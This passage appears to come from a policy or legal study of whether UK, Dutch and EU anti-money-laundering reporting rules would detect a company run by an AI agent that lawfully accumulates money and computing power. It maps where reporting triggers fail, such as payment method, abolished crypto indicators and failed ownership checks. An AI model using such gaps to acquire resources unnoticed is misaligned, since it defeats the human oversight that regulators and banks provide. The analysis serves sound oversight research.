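The leading definition of suspicion comes from the Court of Appeal's *Regina v Hilda Gondwe Da Silva* (2006), which held that a person suspects something if she thinks it possible and the possibility is "more than fanciful". Vague unease is not enough, but the suspicion need not be clear or rest on reasonable grounds. Mrs Da Silva's husband managed coffee bars and submitted time sheets for employees who were not working there. Their wages went into her bank accounts. The trial judge told the jury that "any inkling or fleeting thought" that the money might be criminal was enough to convict her. The Court of Appeal thought this slightly too loose but upheld the conviction. The case concerned an older statute, and the court later applied the same definition to the 2002 Act.

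Banks rely on this definition when customers sue them. Jayesh Shah, a businessman with interests in Zimbabwe, asked HSBC in September 2006 to return about 28.8 million dollars to another bank. HSBC delayed this payment and three others while it reported its suspicions to the authorities. Shah claimed that the Zimbabwean authorities seized assets from him as a result and that he lost about 331 million dollars. In *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2010), the Court of Appeal rejected his argument that an irrational or negligent suspicion could not justify the delay, but it let the case go to trial, where the bank would have to prove that its staff really had been suspicious. HSBC eventually won because its nominated officer had held the suspicion honestly, according to the Law Gazette. By then, investigators had found that the transfers had no connection with crime, according to Clifford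 Chance's *Suspicious minds* (2011).

Shah also argued that a suspicion generated by a computer program would fall outside the Act because no human held it. The Court of Appeal found this point less clear in theory but thought it almost impossible that a bank would send a report without any human input. That was a safer assumption in 2010 than it is now. The point matters less for the reporting duty, because section 330 also applies when an employee has reasonable grounds for suspicion but fails to notice them. The official notes call this a negligence test. An employee who ignores an alarming alert on her screen may have committed the offence even if she suspected nothing.

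The low standard reduces the evidence an employee needs, but she must still think it possible that money laundering is taking place. A banker may be certain that an AI agent is buying as much computing power as it can, and may be frightened by it, but if the purchases are lawful, the low standard in *Da Silva* does not make them reportable.

The standard does have an indirect effect on unusual business, because such business often resembles a known crime. In an earlier case that the Court of Appeal discussed in *Shah*, a company bought mobile phones for 235,000 pounds, including 35,000 pounds of value added tax (VAT), and sold them for 215,000. It seemed to be losing 20,000 pounds, but would make 15,000 once it reclaimed the VAT on its exports. Criminals were using similar chains of phone sales to defraud the tax authority at the time, so the bank had a known crime to suspect. An AI company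 buying computing power with its profits fits no such pattern. The court in *Da Silva* also accepted that a person might suspect something and then honestly dismiss the suspicion after further thought. An analyst who first takes the test company for a front and then finds genuine invoices is in much the same position.

### Whose knowledge counts in a company run by an AI

Under section 340(3), whether money is criminal property depends partly on what the alleged offender knows or suspects. If a shopkeeper accepts the proceeds of a theft as payment, they are criminal property in his hands only if he knows or suspects where they came from. For a company, a court has to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's.

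English judges have traditionally looked for the people who act as the company's "directing mind and will", usually its directors and most senior managers, an approach the House of Lords set out in *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971). The Privy Council was more flexible in *Meridian Global Funds* (1995), holding that a court should decide whose knowledge counts in light of the statute's purpose. It attributed an investment manager's knowledge to a company whose board knew nothing. Parliament went further in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, which makes a company guilty of money laundering and other economic crimes if a senior manager commits them while acting within his authority. But the Act defines a senior manager as an individual, meaning a human being.

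Suppose a customer of the test company pays with stolen money and says so in a message that only the AI agent reads. The owner stopped following the business long ago and suspects nothing. If the court counts only what humans know, the company does not know that the money is stolen and does not commit money laundering by accepting it. A prosecutor could answer that companies would then escape the Act by leaving their correspondence to software, and that under *Meridian* the court should treat what the agent has recorded as known to the company. No English court appears to have decided the point. A criminal court is more likely to count only human knowledge, since judges are reluctant to extend criminal liability by analogy.

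The nearest precedent is *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case in which two trading programs made a bargain at an absurd price. The Court of Appeal had to decide whether one side had known of the other's mistake. It looked at what the programmer had known up to the time of the trades, because the program could only follow the rules he had written. This approach is difficult to transfer to an agent that makes its own plans, because what its developers knew when they trained it is little evidence about a payment it accepts two years later.

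The gap is smaller than it looks for stolen money, because the "alleged offender" whose knowledge counts may also be the bank. A bank that suspects that the money came from crime and moves it for the company risks committing a laundering offence itself, so it has a strong reason to report even if nobody at the company knows about the theft.

A more serious gap is that an AI agent's harmful conduct may not be a crime. Under section 340, it does not matter who carried out the criminal conduct, but the conduct must still be an offence, and many offences require a guilty mind. Fraud, for example, requires dishonesty. If an AI agent tricks customers into overpaying, and no human intended or knew of it, there may be no fraud. The customers' money would then not be the proceeds of crime, unless the company had committed one of the regulatory offences that need no guilty mind.

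A recent extension of corporate liability does not close this gap. Since September 2025, large organisations have been liable for failing to prevent fraud by an employee, agent or other associated person who intends to benefit them (Mondaq, *The SFO Publishes Its 2025-26 Annual Report*, 2026). "Agent" in this law means a person acting for the organisation, and that person must commit the fraud. The test company, with revenue of about 1.6 million euros and no staff, is also far too small for the law to apply.

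### Asking for consent to proceed

A bank may suspect that money a customer has asked it to pay out comes from crime. Section 338 of the Act lets the bank report its suspicion and ask the National Crime Agency (NCA) for consent before making the payment. If the NCA consents, the bank can pay without committing a laundering offence. The NCA calls this a defence against money laundering, or DAML.

If the NCA does not reply within seven working days, the bank may treat the silence as consent. A refusal starts a 31-day moratorium, during which investigators can apply for a court order to freeze the money. Since 2017 they have also been able to ask a court to extend the moratorium by up to 186 days. If the moratorium ends without a freezing order, the bank can go ahead. In Shah's case, HSBC reported the largest payment on 21 September 2006 and received consent on 2 October, the seventh working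 day. Meanwhile, HSBC could tell him only that it was "complying with its UK statutory obligations", because banks are banned from warning customers about reports.

Such a delay would affect an agent that rents its computing month by month. Seven working days might only make a bill late, but a long moratorium could interrupt the service the agent runs on. The process can start only if the bank suspects crime, so the NCA cannot begin it just because it is worried about a company.

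Parliament has gradually reduced the number of cases in which banks need consent. They may operate an account without it when a suspect transaction is below a set limit, which rose from £250 to £1,000 and then, in July 2025, to £3,000, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*. Section 330 still requires banks to report suspicious transactions below the limit.

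The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 added a similar exemption, with the same upper limit, for a bank that is closing an account and paying the customer the remaining balance. Under Part 7 of the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 as amended, this exemption appears to apply only if the bank has completed its customer due diligence. So a bank that suspects crime and is closing an account because those checks have failed generally has to ask for consent before it returns the money.

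### The parallel duty for terrorist financing

Section 21A of the Terrorism Act 2000 similarly requires the same businesses to report when they know or suspect, or have reasonable grounds to know or suspect, that somebody has committed one of the Act's terrorist financing offences. They can ask for consent under this Act too. The offences include raising or holding money intended for terrorism, even if it comes from a salary or a lawful business.

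The trigger therefore depends on what the money is for, not where it came from. A reporting duty aimed at dangerous AI systems would need the same structure, because the concern about lawful accumulation is about later use. The existing duty does not cover such accumulation, because terrorism under the Act involves serious violence, serious damage or similar action, or the threat of it, meant to influence a government or intimidate the public in support of a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. A company saving up for more servers does not meet this definition, and a banker who cannot rule out some future harm has only the kind of vague unease held insufficient in *Da Silva*.

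Few reports concern terrorist financing. The UKFIU passed 1,101 to the counter-terrorism police in the year to March 2025, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*. CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows that requests for consent in terrorist financing cases led to the restraint of £3.2 million that year.

### Volumes and recent changes

The UKFIU received 866,616 reports in the year to March 2025, about a fifth of the American total for a population about a fifth of the size. Fully licensed banks sent more than half of them, electronic money and payment firms about 141,000, and crypto-asset exchanges 14,153. Firms that described themselves as IT or software businesses sent 46. Section 330 does not apply to cloud providers as such, although they may report voluntarily. The low figure for IT and software businesses suggests that the companies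 that would see an AI agent's computing bills rarely report to the UKFIU.

The NCA's tables show 57,666 requests for consent, about one report in fifteen. Requests have fallen from a peak of about 105,000 in the year to March 2021, which the UKFIU attributes partly to increases in the amount below which banks need no consent. According to CILEx Regulation, decisions took 2.8 days on average. The Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026) reports that 2,048 freezing orders, forfeitures and restraints denied suspected criminals 382.6 million pounds, 59 per cent more than the year before.

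Two recent amendments to section 330 narrow what a bank must report. Since October 2023, a bank has not had to report a suspicion that arises only from an immigration check on a customer. A similar exception took effect on 2 February 2026 for suspicions that arise only from a search the government can require banks to make, for accounts that may show a benefit claimant to be ineligible. The new fraud offence of September 2025 widens what a bank must report, because every new offence adds to the criminal conduct whose proceeds can be laundered. A future offence of running an unregistered autonomous company would bring that company's income within section 330 without any change to the reporting law.

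A smaller step, changing the industry guidance approved by the Treasury, would not need Parliament. A court must consider whether a person followed this guidance when deciding whether they broke section 330. The guidance could list an owner's inability to explain who runs their company as a warning sign of laundering, and could mention AI agents explicitly. It could not oblige banks to report a company whose money is clearly legitimate.

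### The test company at a British bank

In the plain version, the company's bank has nothing to report, because the invoices and the working product remove any suspicion that the company is a front. The company's accountant has the same duty as the bank and may know more, perhaps after months of emailing the agent without hearing from the owner, but everything the accountant has seen is also lawful. A real company of this kind would be easier to report than the invented one, because businesses often commit minor offences, and money a business knowingly saves by committing one is criminal property. Such a report would be about the minor offence and would mention the agent's growing resources only by chance.

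The Money Laundering Regulations 2017 also matter for the unexplained-control version. They require a bank to identify a company's beneficial owner and to take reasonable measures to understand who controls the company. The registered owner is still the beneficial owner, because he holds the shares. But he cannot say who runs the business, so the bank cannot complete the check on control. If a bank cannot carry out the required checks, regulation 31 requires it to stop transactions through the account, end the relationship and consider whether it must report.

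The duty to "consider" a report only requires the bank to ask itself whether the tests in the 2002 Act or the Terrorism Act are met. A failed check does not automatically meet them, whereas the coming EU regulation makes a failed check a ground for reporting in itself. The bank would probably report in this case anyway, because the owner looks like a front man and, after *Da Silva*, the bank needs only a more than fanciful possibility that a criminal is behind him. It must also return the balance, and because that is well above 3,000 pounds, it would ask for consent.

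The National Crime Agency's *SARs Reporter Booklet* describes a case in which a business could not adequately explain the source or purpose of a payment. Its website was basic and generic, and it had links to another business suspected of fraud. The bank or other firm that reported it asked for consent, and the UKFIU refused. Investigators came to suspect that the director was a money mule, someone who moves criminal money for others, and obtained an order freezing more than 60,000 pounds.

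The test company resembles this business at first, but it has real customers and no link to fraud. A court can freeze an account only if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the money came from unlawful conduct or that somebody intends to use it for such conduct. The investigators would look for a hidden criminal, find paid invoices and an AI agent, and probably have to release the money, though they would now know that the agent exists. The bank would have closed the account, but the company could take its full balance to another bank.

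In the cross-border version, payments of 30,000 to 50,000 euros abroad or into crypto-assets prompt no routine report, because British banks do not have to report transfers to the NCA for their size alone. The bank can resolve any questions by looking at invoices from foreign sellers of computing. It might find a growing reserve of crypto-assets puzzling, but the money was lawful when it left the account, and moving it does not make it criminal. The exchange that receives the money has even less reason to find the transfer unusual.

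Foreign customers create another risk, because their income can be the proceeds of crime even if their business is legal where it operates. Under section 340, conduct abroad counts as criminal if it would be an offence in Britain. Section 330 has an exception for laundering that is lawful where it takes place, unless the conduct would be a serious offence in Britain. If the company sold software to a licensed cannabis shop in Canada, its bank could have to consider reporting the shop's payments, however small.

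## Netherlands: reports of unusual transactions

A Dutch bank decides whether a transaction is unusual and, if it is, reports it to the Dutch FIU, FIU-Nederland, which then decides whether it is suspicious and passes it on only if it is. American and British banks make the whole judgement themselves. The test company earns 400,000 euros a month without any staff, which is unusual in the everyday sense. The Dutch system therefore looks better suited to catching it than the American or British one, but whether it is depends on how Dutch law defines "unusual" and "suspicious".

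### Why banks do not decide what is suspicious

The Netherlands has required reports of unusual transactions since 1994, when its first reporting act took effect. The current law is the Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing (Prevention) Act, known by its Dutch initials, Wwft. It merged the reporting act with an act on identifying customers and took effect on 1 August 2008, according to Kamerstukken, the published papers of the Dutch parliament.

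The division exists because banks cannot see police information. A bank knows its own customers' payments and what is normal in its line of business. Unlike a bank, FIU-Nederland can check whether a customer is a suspect in a criminal case and what other banks have reported about the same person.

FIU-Nederland's *2025 Annual review* describes a case in which the division of work functioned as intended. Three banks reported several dozen transactions by two healthcare companies, mainly because of the many cash withdrawals. The banks were legally required only to notice and report the unusual movement of money. FIU-Nederland then found that a liquidator had already established fraud by two of the people involved, that one suspect had a long criminal record, and that the payroll tax data of one of them contained irregularities. The Labour Authority later arrested several people on suspicion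 of laundering more than 1 million euros.

FIU-Nederland is administratively part of the national police but decides independently. When its head formally declares a transaction suspicious, the unit makes it available to investigative, intelligence and security services.

### The list of indicators

Under the Wwft, an unusual transaction is one that counts as unusual under the indicators provided for in article 15, according to the bill in another of the Kamerstukken. A transaction that meets no indicator is therefore not unusual in law, however odd it may be. The government sets the indicators in an annex to a decree, Staatsblad's *Uitvoeringsbesluit Wwft 2018* (2018), with a separate list for each kind of business.

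The current list for banks, which FIU-the Netherlands' *Banks* gives in English, has six entries. Five of them are objective indicators:

- an exchange of 10,000 euros or more in cash into another currency or into larger notes;
- a cash deposit of 10,000 euros or more onto a credit card or prepaid card;
- the use of a credit card or prepaid card for a transaction of 15,000 euros or more;
- a money transfer of 2,000 euros or more;
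- a transaction that the bank has reported to the police or the public prosecutor in connection with money laundering or terrorist financing.

If a transaction meets an objective indicator, the bank must report it even when it knows what the payment was for. Unlike the others, the last entry has no amount and depends on an earlier judgement by the bank. It ensures that FIU-Nederland learns of cases a bank has reported directly to the police.

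The decree takes its definition of "money transfer" from the EU's payment services directive, where it means a service that takes money from a sender and pays it to a recipient without opening a payment account for either of them. This covers a worker sending cash home through a money transfer shop, but not a company paying a supplier from its bank account, whatever the amount and wherever the supplier is. Without this restriction, Dutch banks would have to report most business payments.

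The sixth entry, the subjective indicator, covers any transaction that the bank has "reason to believe may be related to" money laundering or the financing of terrorism. The words "reason to believe" and "may" set a low standard, perhaps as low as the "more than fanciful" possibility that English courts require. But the possible link must be to one of those crimes, whereas the American rule on unexplained transactions does not mention crime. On paper, the American trigger is therefore wider than the Dutch one, even though only the Dutch regime is named after unusual transactions.

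The Dutch trigger is also slightly narrower than the British one because Dutch criminal law distinguishes crimes from minor violations, and money laundering covers only the proceeds of crimes. A British bank employee would have to report the unlicensed street seller's 60 pounds, but in the Netherlands the seller would usually have committed only a minor violation.

### Examples that need no crime

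Guidance from one Dutch supervisor gives a broader impression. Bureau Financieel Toezicht (BFT) supervises notaries, accountants, tax advisers and similar professions, while the central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), supervises banks. BFT's *Annex 1 Examples of the subjective indicator for reporting unusual transactions* (2024) lists dozens of situations that should make a professional consider a report. Many involve no offence, such as transactions with no clear economic or legitimate purpose, transactions that do not fit the economic profile of the business, companies whose control structure is not transparent, and companies effectively run by people with no officially registered position.

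The test company's accountant would recognise several of these. The AI agent makes every decision but holds no position in the company register. It also never meets the accountant in person, and the list includes avoiding a meeting without reason. An accountant would be unwise to disregard the example on the ground that an AI agent may not be one of the "persons" BFT had in mind. The example is meant to cover cases where someone other than the registered director gives the orders, and the accountant may not know at first that the orders come from software.

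These examples cannot widen the subjective indicator, because a supervisor's guidance ranks below a government decree. BFT accepts this and stresses that a transaction matching an example does not automatically have to be reported. It also notes that criminal, administrative and disciplinary courts have given significant weight to earlier versions of the list, so an accountant who ignores an example takes a risk.

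The idea of an acceptable explanation connects the guidance to the decree. Under BFT's guidance, a situation on the list is potentially unusual if the accountant cannot give an acceptable explanation for it. The accountant must ask further questions, obtain supporting documents and record the findings. If the explanation holds up, there is nothing to report. If it does not and the signs are serious enough, the accountant must report, even without proof of money laundering or a full understanding of the transaction. BFT also warns against reporting lightly, since these professions owe their clients confidentiality.

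Dutch criminal law gives a reason to treat a missing explanation as a sign of crime. Courts can convict somebody of money laundering without identifying the predicate offence. If the circumstances justify a presumption of laundering, the court expects the suspect to give a concrete and verifiable account of where the money came from that is not highly improbable from the start. The court may convict a suspect who gives no account. In Dutch law, unexplained money is therefore closer to criminal money than the indicator's wording suggests, and BFT's examples are a defensible description of when a link with laundering becomes possible.

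By the same reasoning, a good explanation ends the duty to report, as it does under the American rule, even if the explanation is alarming in other ways. The subjective indicator covers only a possible link with laundering, and a good explanation removes that possibility.

### What became of three million reports

FIU-Nederland received 3,055,362 reports of unusual transactions from 1,779 institutions in 2025. That year it declared 92,043 transactions suspicious and put them into 15,068 files. FIU-Nederland's *2025 Jaaroverzicht*, the Dutch edition of its annual review, is more reliable for the breakdown by type of business than the English edition, where some row labels are beside the wrong figures. The English table lists 1,386,790 reports under crypto-asset firms, but these reports came from payment service providers, which process payments for web shops. The English text also uses "suspicious"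 in several places where the Dutch has "unusual".

Objective indicators accounted for 60 per cent of the reports and the subjective indicator for 40 per cent. The subjective indicator accounted for 81 to 88 per cent of the transactions that FIU-Nederland declared suspicious, depending on how the file began. Multiplying these shares by the totals gives a rough yield for each kind of report.

| Basis of report | Reports in 2025 | Declared suspicious | Yield | Of these, from FIU-Nederland's own research |
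|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective indicator | about 1,833,000 | about 11,900 | 0.65% | about 4,900 |
| Subjective indicator | about 1,222,000 | about 80,100 | 6.6% | about 32,700 |
| All reports | 3,055,362 | 92,043 | 3.0% | 37,545 |

About one in 15 subjective reports ended in a declaration, compared with one in 150 objective reports. These figures are approximate because the published shares are rounded and files completed in 2025 may contain transactions that businesses reported in earlier years, but neither problem could account for a tenfold difference.

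Payments with no link to the Netherlands explain part of the difference, so not all of it reflects how well fixed amounts work. Payment service providers filed about two thirds of all objective reports, and nine in ten of the transactions they reported had no such link. If a German customer buys from an Italian web shop that uses a Dutch payment firm, the Dutch firm may have to report the payment. FIU-Nederland shares such transactions with the Italian and German FIUs and has little reason to open a Dutch file.

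Banks filed 630,461 reports, 89 per cent of them subjective, and FIU-Nederland declared 58,013 of the reported transactions suspicious. That is about 9 per cent, which is above the average. The share for accountants was about 15 per cent, but they filed only 3,810 reports.

These figures overstate the chance that a report on an unknown company will be declared suspicious. About half of the suspicious transactions (47,047) came from matching reports with people whom investigators had already registered as suspects. Another 7,451 came from investigators' requests for help with a current case. If the police have never been interested in a company's owner, FIU-Nederland's own research has to pick up the report. That research starts from intelligence, foreign requests and thematic searches of the database, and it led to a declaration for about 2.7 per cent of subjective reports and 0.27 per cent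 of objective ones.

Staffing explains some of this. FIU-Nederland ended 2025 with the equivalent of 114 full-time staff, about one for every 27,000 new reports. FIU-Nederland says objective reports usually contain little context and often give no starting point for an analysis by themselves. They become useful later, when an analyst already looking into a person wants to know what that person owns or has bought.

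### Adding and dropping indicators

Because the indicators are in a decree, the government can change them without a new act of parliament. Ministers have used such powers for decades. The finance and justice ministers reissued the list under the earlier reporting act after consulting the reporting centre of the time (Staatscourant, *Regeling indicatoren ongebruikelijke transacties 2005*, 2005). A later decree deleted an indicator for transactions by or for anyone based in a country that the European Commission had listed as high-risk (Staatsblad, 2019).

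The latest deletion directly affects the test company. Crypto firms used to have to report every crypto-related transaction of 15,000 euros or more. This indicator disappeared with the arrival of MiCAR, the EU regulation on crypto-asset markets, which has applied to Dutch crypto firms since 30 December 2024. Reports from crypto exchange services fell from 578,312 in 2024 to 327,826 in 2025.

The loss of the indicator caused only part of this fall. Under MiCAR a crypto firm needs a licence only in its home country, so many firms with a head office elsewhere no longer report in the Netherlands. Some of the firms that stayed moved into a new category partway through the year, when they received their licences.

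The new category gives a better idea of the lasting effect. The licensed firms filed 8,332 reports in 2025, all on the subjective indicator. Among firms still reporting under the old category of exchange service, 93 per cent of reports were objective. This is probably because the old indicator continued to apply to firms until they obtained the new licence. If so, objective reports from this sector will largely disappear.

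FIU-Nederland does not think the change has weakened its access to information, because European FIUs still share relevant transactions with each other. That is reasonable for transactions that look criminal to somebody, but it does not help with a large, lawful purchase that nobody suspects. If no firm in any country reports the purchase, the FIUs have no information about it to share.

Supervisors can also change the number of reports without changing the list. Credit card companies filed 10,771 reports in 2023 and 421,189 in 2024, after DNB instructed them to report all forms of fraud, retrospectively where necessary. The number fell to 191,008 in 2025, once much of the backlog was gone. Fraud is a crime and already falls within the subjective indicator, so DNB could not use this method to make banks report lawful companies. It could, however, tell banks to treat an owner who cannot name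 the person in charge as a reason to report.

To cover lawful companies, the government would need a new objective indicator, such as any payment of 15,000 euros or more for computing by a company without employees. The test company would meet it within months, but so would many small software firms whose owners work alone and rent a lot of server capacity. The yield of existing objective reports suggests that hardly any of the new ones would be useful. The ministers would also have to present the indicator as a way of detecting money laundering or terrorist financing, because the Wwft exists to prevent those. The indicator would not last long, since the EU regulation replaces the Dutch rules in July 2027.

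### The test company at a Dutch bank

In the plain version, all payments are invoiced transfers between bank accounts, so no objective indicator applies. The company's real customers and working product are an acceptable explanation for its growth, so the bank does not report under the subjective indicator either.

This result could change if the company paid by credit card. Cloud providers commonly accept credit cards, and in the trials with real money the agents usually had a payment card. If the test company paid a single computing bill of 15,000 euros by credit card, the objective indicator would apply and FIU-Nederland would receive a report. With revenue of 400,000 euros a month and a surplus that goes into computing, the company could soon have such bills every month. FIU-Nederland would receive no report if the company paid the same bill by bank transfer. Of the American, British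 and Dutch rules, this is the only one that could bring the plain company to an FIU's attention purely because of the size of an ordinary payment to a supplier, and whether it applies depends on how the company pays.

The resulting report would contain the amount, the date, and the names of the company and the cloud provider. It would not show that an AI agent had ordered the computing. A series of such reports would still show spending rising month after month, which would be useful to an analyst who had some other reason to look up the company.

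In the unexplained-control version, the bank must first identify the beneficial owner. Under the 2018 decree, this includes anyone who holds more than 25 per cent of a private company's shares, so the registered owner qualifies. If the bank doubts that he is in control, the decree, following the FATF standard, requires it to name the company's directors. In a company this small, the owner is probably the only director. The bank would then record his name either way and still not know who runs the business.

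The bank must still understand how the company is controlled. If it cannot, the Wwft requires it to end the relationship. The bank must report a failed check only if there are also indications that the customer is involved in money laundering or terrorist financing. The Dutch rule is therefore closer to the British duty to consider a report than to the coming European rule.

A Dutch bank would very probably find such indications. The annual review describes criminals who specialise in recruiting straw owners, and professional launderers who then set up companies in those owners' names. An owner who cannot say who manages his company looks like one of these recruits. The subjective indicator requires only a reason to believe that the payments may be related to laundering, and FIU-the Netherlands gives a customer's refusal to identify himself as an example of when to report. The accountant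 has BFT's examples of straw men and unregistered persons in charge, and would probably report too, unless the owner produced the contract for the AI agent and took back control.

In the cross-border version, the transfers of 30,000 to 50,000 euros to foreign accounts are far above the 2,000-euro threshold, but they don't count as money transfers under the decree because they leave from a bank account. The bank has no reason to report payments for computing if they match the invoices.

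Until the old indicator was abolished at the end of 2024, a Dutch crypto exchange would have had to report every one of these crypto-asset purchases, since each is at least twice the old limit. A licensed exchange now reports them only if it has reason to believe they may be related to money laundering or terrorist financing. Like an American or British exchange, it probably has no such reason. If its head office is in another EU country, it would send any report there instead of to the Netherlands.

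A growing crypto reserve appears in the company's books, so the accountant is the more likely one to report it. BFT includes a preference for crypto-assets among its examples because, it says, they leave no trace. The accountant, like an American bank, would probably accept the explanation that the reserve is for future computing costs. BFT expects the accountant to write down the enquiry and its outcome, whereas American regulators have told banks that they need not document a decision not to file. The accountant's note might be the only document outside the company that mentions the agent, and it would stay in the accountant's records.

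### Could FIU-Nederland declare the company suspicious?

Suppose FIU-Nederland has received a report on the company, either because of a credit card payment or because the owner looked like a straw man. Under article 13 of the Wwft, it analyses unusual transactions to determine whether the data may be relevant to preventing and detecting money laundering, the underlying offences or terrorist financing. If so, it declares the transactions suspicious. "May be relevant" is again a low standard, but it applies only to those crimes.

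The annual review describes the working test slightly differently. FIU-Nederland declares a transaction suspicious if its analysis reveals sufficient investigative interest or clear links with one of the three subjects. "Investigative interest" is broader than the Dutch term, *opsporingsbelang*. *Opsporing* means the investigation of criminal offences, so wanting to know what an AI agent will do with its computing next year does not qualify.

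FIU-Nederland therefore could not lawfully declare the plain or the cross-border version suspicious, because in both the money is honestly earned, the owner is known, and nothing points to a crime. The reports would stay in the database, where a later thematic search might find them.

The unexplained-control version is harder. An analyst who picked up the report could check police records and request further information from the bank, a power that FIU-Nederland used 2,849 times in 2025. She would find a highly profitable company that had no labour costs, paid its taxes and satisfied its customers, and whose owner had no criminal record. The healthcare case also involved high profits and remarkably low labour costs, but together with fraud and a criminal record. As long as the analyst could not tell who controlled the company, a hidden criminal would remain a real possibility, and FIU-Nederland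 could properly declare the transactions suspicious on that basis.

FIU-Nederland can declare the transactions suspicious and pass on the file while it is unclear who runs the company. It would lose that ground if it discovered that the controller was an AI agent working under a valid contract and earning its money lawfully, although this is what worries AI researchers. The outcome therefore depends on whether the file leaves the unit before or after somebody finds out about the agent.

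A file that left FIU-Nederland in time would most likely go to the national police, which received 50 per cent of the files from FIU-Nederland's own research, or to the FIOD, the fiscal investigation service, which received 43 per cent. Neither has much use for a file on a law-abiding company. FIU-Nederland can also supply the intelligence and security services, whose work is not confined to crimes already committed. This is an advantage, but these services receive transactions only after FIU-Nederland has declared them suspicious, and that test is based on crime. The published list of recipients does not name these services, perhaps because their share is secret.

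FIU-Nederland may also study developments in money laundering and inform public bodies about them. In 2025 it alerted the Ministry of Justice and Security to the misuse of two healthcare subsidy schemes. It could similarly warn that companies run by AI agents are hard to tell apart from companies with straw owners. Such a warning would not require a declaration about any particular company. The ministry would learn that AI-run companies exist, but probably not which ones they are.

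In its June 2026 review, FIU-Nederland expected to gain the power to suspend transactions from July 2026 under an act against organised crime, a year before EU rules introduce a similar power. Unlike the British authorities, the Dutch unit could then hold up a payment without waiting for the bank to ask for consent. But the power serves the unit's existing task, so FIU-Nederland would need a possible link with crime or terrorist financing before using it. In the unexplained-control version, it would have that possible link for as long as nobody knew who was in charge.

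## European Union: the single reporting rule that applies from July 2027

From 10 July 2027, banks in every EU country will report under the same rule, Article 69 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024). The EU's earlier laws on reporting were directives, which left each member state to write its own law, and the Netherlands used that freedom to keep its system of unusual transactions. A regulation applies directly, so the Dutch indicators will lapse, including the credit card rule that could have put the plain version of the test company into FIU-Nederland's database.

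### The Dutch bill

The Netherlands still has to repeal the Wwft and adapt its rules on supervision, ownership registers and the FIU's powers. The government put a bill for this, the Iwt, out to consultation in 2025. In a progress letter published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate, ministers planned the bill's next step for the first half of 2026. Members of the VVD, a liberal party, were still asking in 2026 when the minister expected to submit it, according to lower house records (Tweede Kamer, 2026). The bill does not appear to have become law.

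A delay would not postpone Article 69, because EU regulations take precedence over conflicting national law. But while the Wwft remained in force, banks might not know whether its fixed amounts still applied.

The government explains the new reporting duty in section 3.5 of the draft's explanatory memorandum, Internetconsultatie.nl's *Memorie van toelichting*. The indicators will disappear with the decree that contains them, and the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) will issue guidelines on what is suspicious. The government adds that "suspicious transaction" is only a collective name for whatever businesses must report under the regulation. It is separate from the suspicion that Dutch criminal procedure requires before the police may treat somebody as a suspect. A bank does not need the evidence a detective would need to report a transaction, so the change from "unusual" to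 "suspicious" is smaller than it sounds.

### Article 69 step by step

A bank must report promptly, on its own initiative, if it "knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect" a link with crime or terrorist financing. As in Britain, reasonable grounds are enough. The regulation does not define suspicion, and the English test of a "more than fanciful" possibility has no authority in the EU. The EU's Court of Justice will have the final say on how much suspicion a bank needs.

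The suspicion must be that funds or activities are the proceeds of criminal activity, or "are related to terrorist financing or criminal activity". The last three words take the duty beyond FATF's standard, because money can be related to a crime without coming from one. In the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles, lawmakers give the example of funds that somebody will use to buy illicit goods, even if nothing suggests that the funds came from an illicit source. British law has a reporting duty of this kind for terrorist financing. The EU extends it to crime in general. (The recital describes banks as being "able" to report such cases, which is weaker than a duty, but the article itself is compulsory.)

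This difference between Article 69 and the older regimes is the most relevant to the worry about AI, which concerns what an agent will do with lawfully earned money. Suppose the test company began paying a seller of stolen passwords. Its bank would have to report the payments if it suspected what they were for, even though all the money came from lawful sales. But the bank must suspect a crime, and not knowing what an agent will use its servers for is not enough.

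Springlex's *Article 69 Reporting of suspicions* (2024) shows that the regulation takes its definition of criminal activity from a 2018 directive and adds corruption and fraud against the EU's own finances. Broadly, the directive covers offences with a maximum prison sentence of more than one year, along with a list of named crimes. Member states may keep wider definitions of the crimes behind money laundering, so the "single" rule can reach further in one country than in another. A bank that does not know which crime lies behind the money may leave that part of the report blank.

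There is no minimum amount. Article 69 also lists the circumstances on which a bank must base a suspicion: the characteristics of the customer and its counterparts, the size and nature of a transaction, its methods and patterns, links between transactions, and the origin, destination or use of the money. The bank may add any other circumstance it knows of, including a mismatch with what it learned when it checked the customer. Nearly all of these circumstances are relevant to the test company, which grows very fast, pays no wages and spends its surplus on computing. But they must still point to crime. Article 69 has no equivalent of the American rule on unexplained transactions.

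Two further provisions affect companies that no bank reports. Article 77 requires a bank to keep a record of its assessment even when it decides not to report, normally until five years after the customer has left. American banks have no such duty. An FIU may also ask any bank for information without first receiving a report, and the bank must answer within five working days, or in less than 24 hours in urgent cases. Dutch law now requires only a prompt answer, according to Osborne Clarke's *Key Implications of the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (AMLR)* (2026). The FIU could therefore obtain an analyst's note that "an AI agent runs this company" years after it was written, but only if it had some reason within its own tasks to ask for it.

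### When a bank cannot complete its checks

Banks must also report "suspicions arising from the inability to conduct customer due diligence". This could mean that banks must report every failed check to the FIU. There is a practical case for that reading, because if a bank closes an account without telling anyone, the next bank and the authorities won't know about the problem.

The wording favours a narrower reading. The clause requires banks to report suspicions rather than failed checks, and to do so "in accordance with" the duty described above, which concerns crime and terrorist financing. Article 21, which deals directly with failed checks, requires the bank to end the relationship but only to consider filing a report. It would also be odd to require a suspicion report from a bank that suspects nobody and cannot finish its checks because a foreign company register is offline.

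The clause still changes when Dutch banks report a failed check. Under the Wwft, a failed check leads to a report only if there are also indications of laundering or terrorist financing. Under Article 69, a bank can base the suspicion it reports on the failed check alone, but it must infer that something criminal may explain the failure.

If no human being can be identified as a company's ultimate owner or controller, the regulation requires the company to give its bank a statement saying so, explain why, and name its senior managers instead. If the statement is convincing, the bank can probably complete its checks without becoming suspicious, but most banks would report a company that gave a poor explanation or none. The company must also send the statement to the national ownership register, so officials with access to the register could find companies without a known controller even if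 no bank had suspected them. This makes the register a more promising source on AI-run companies than the suspicion reports.

### The fixed amounts that survive

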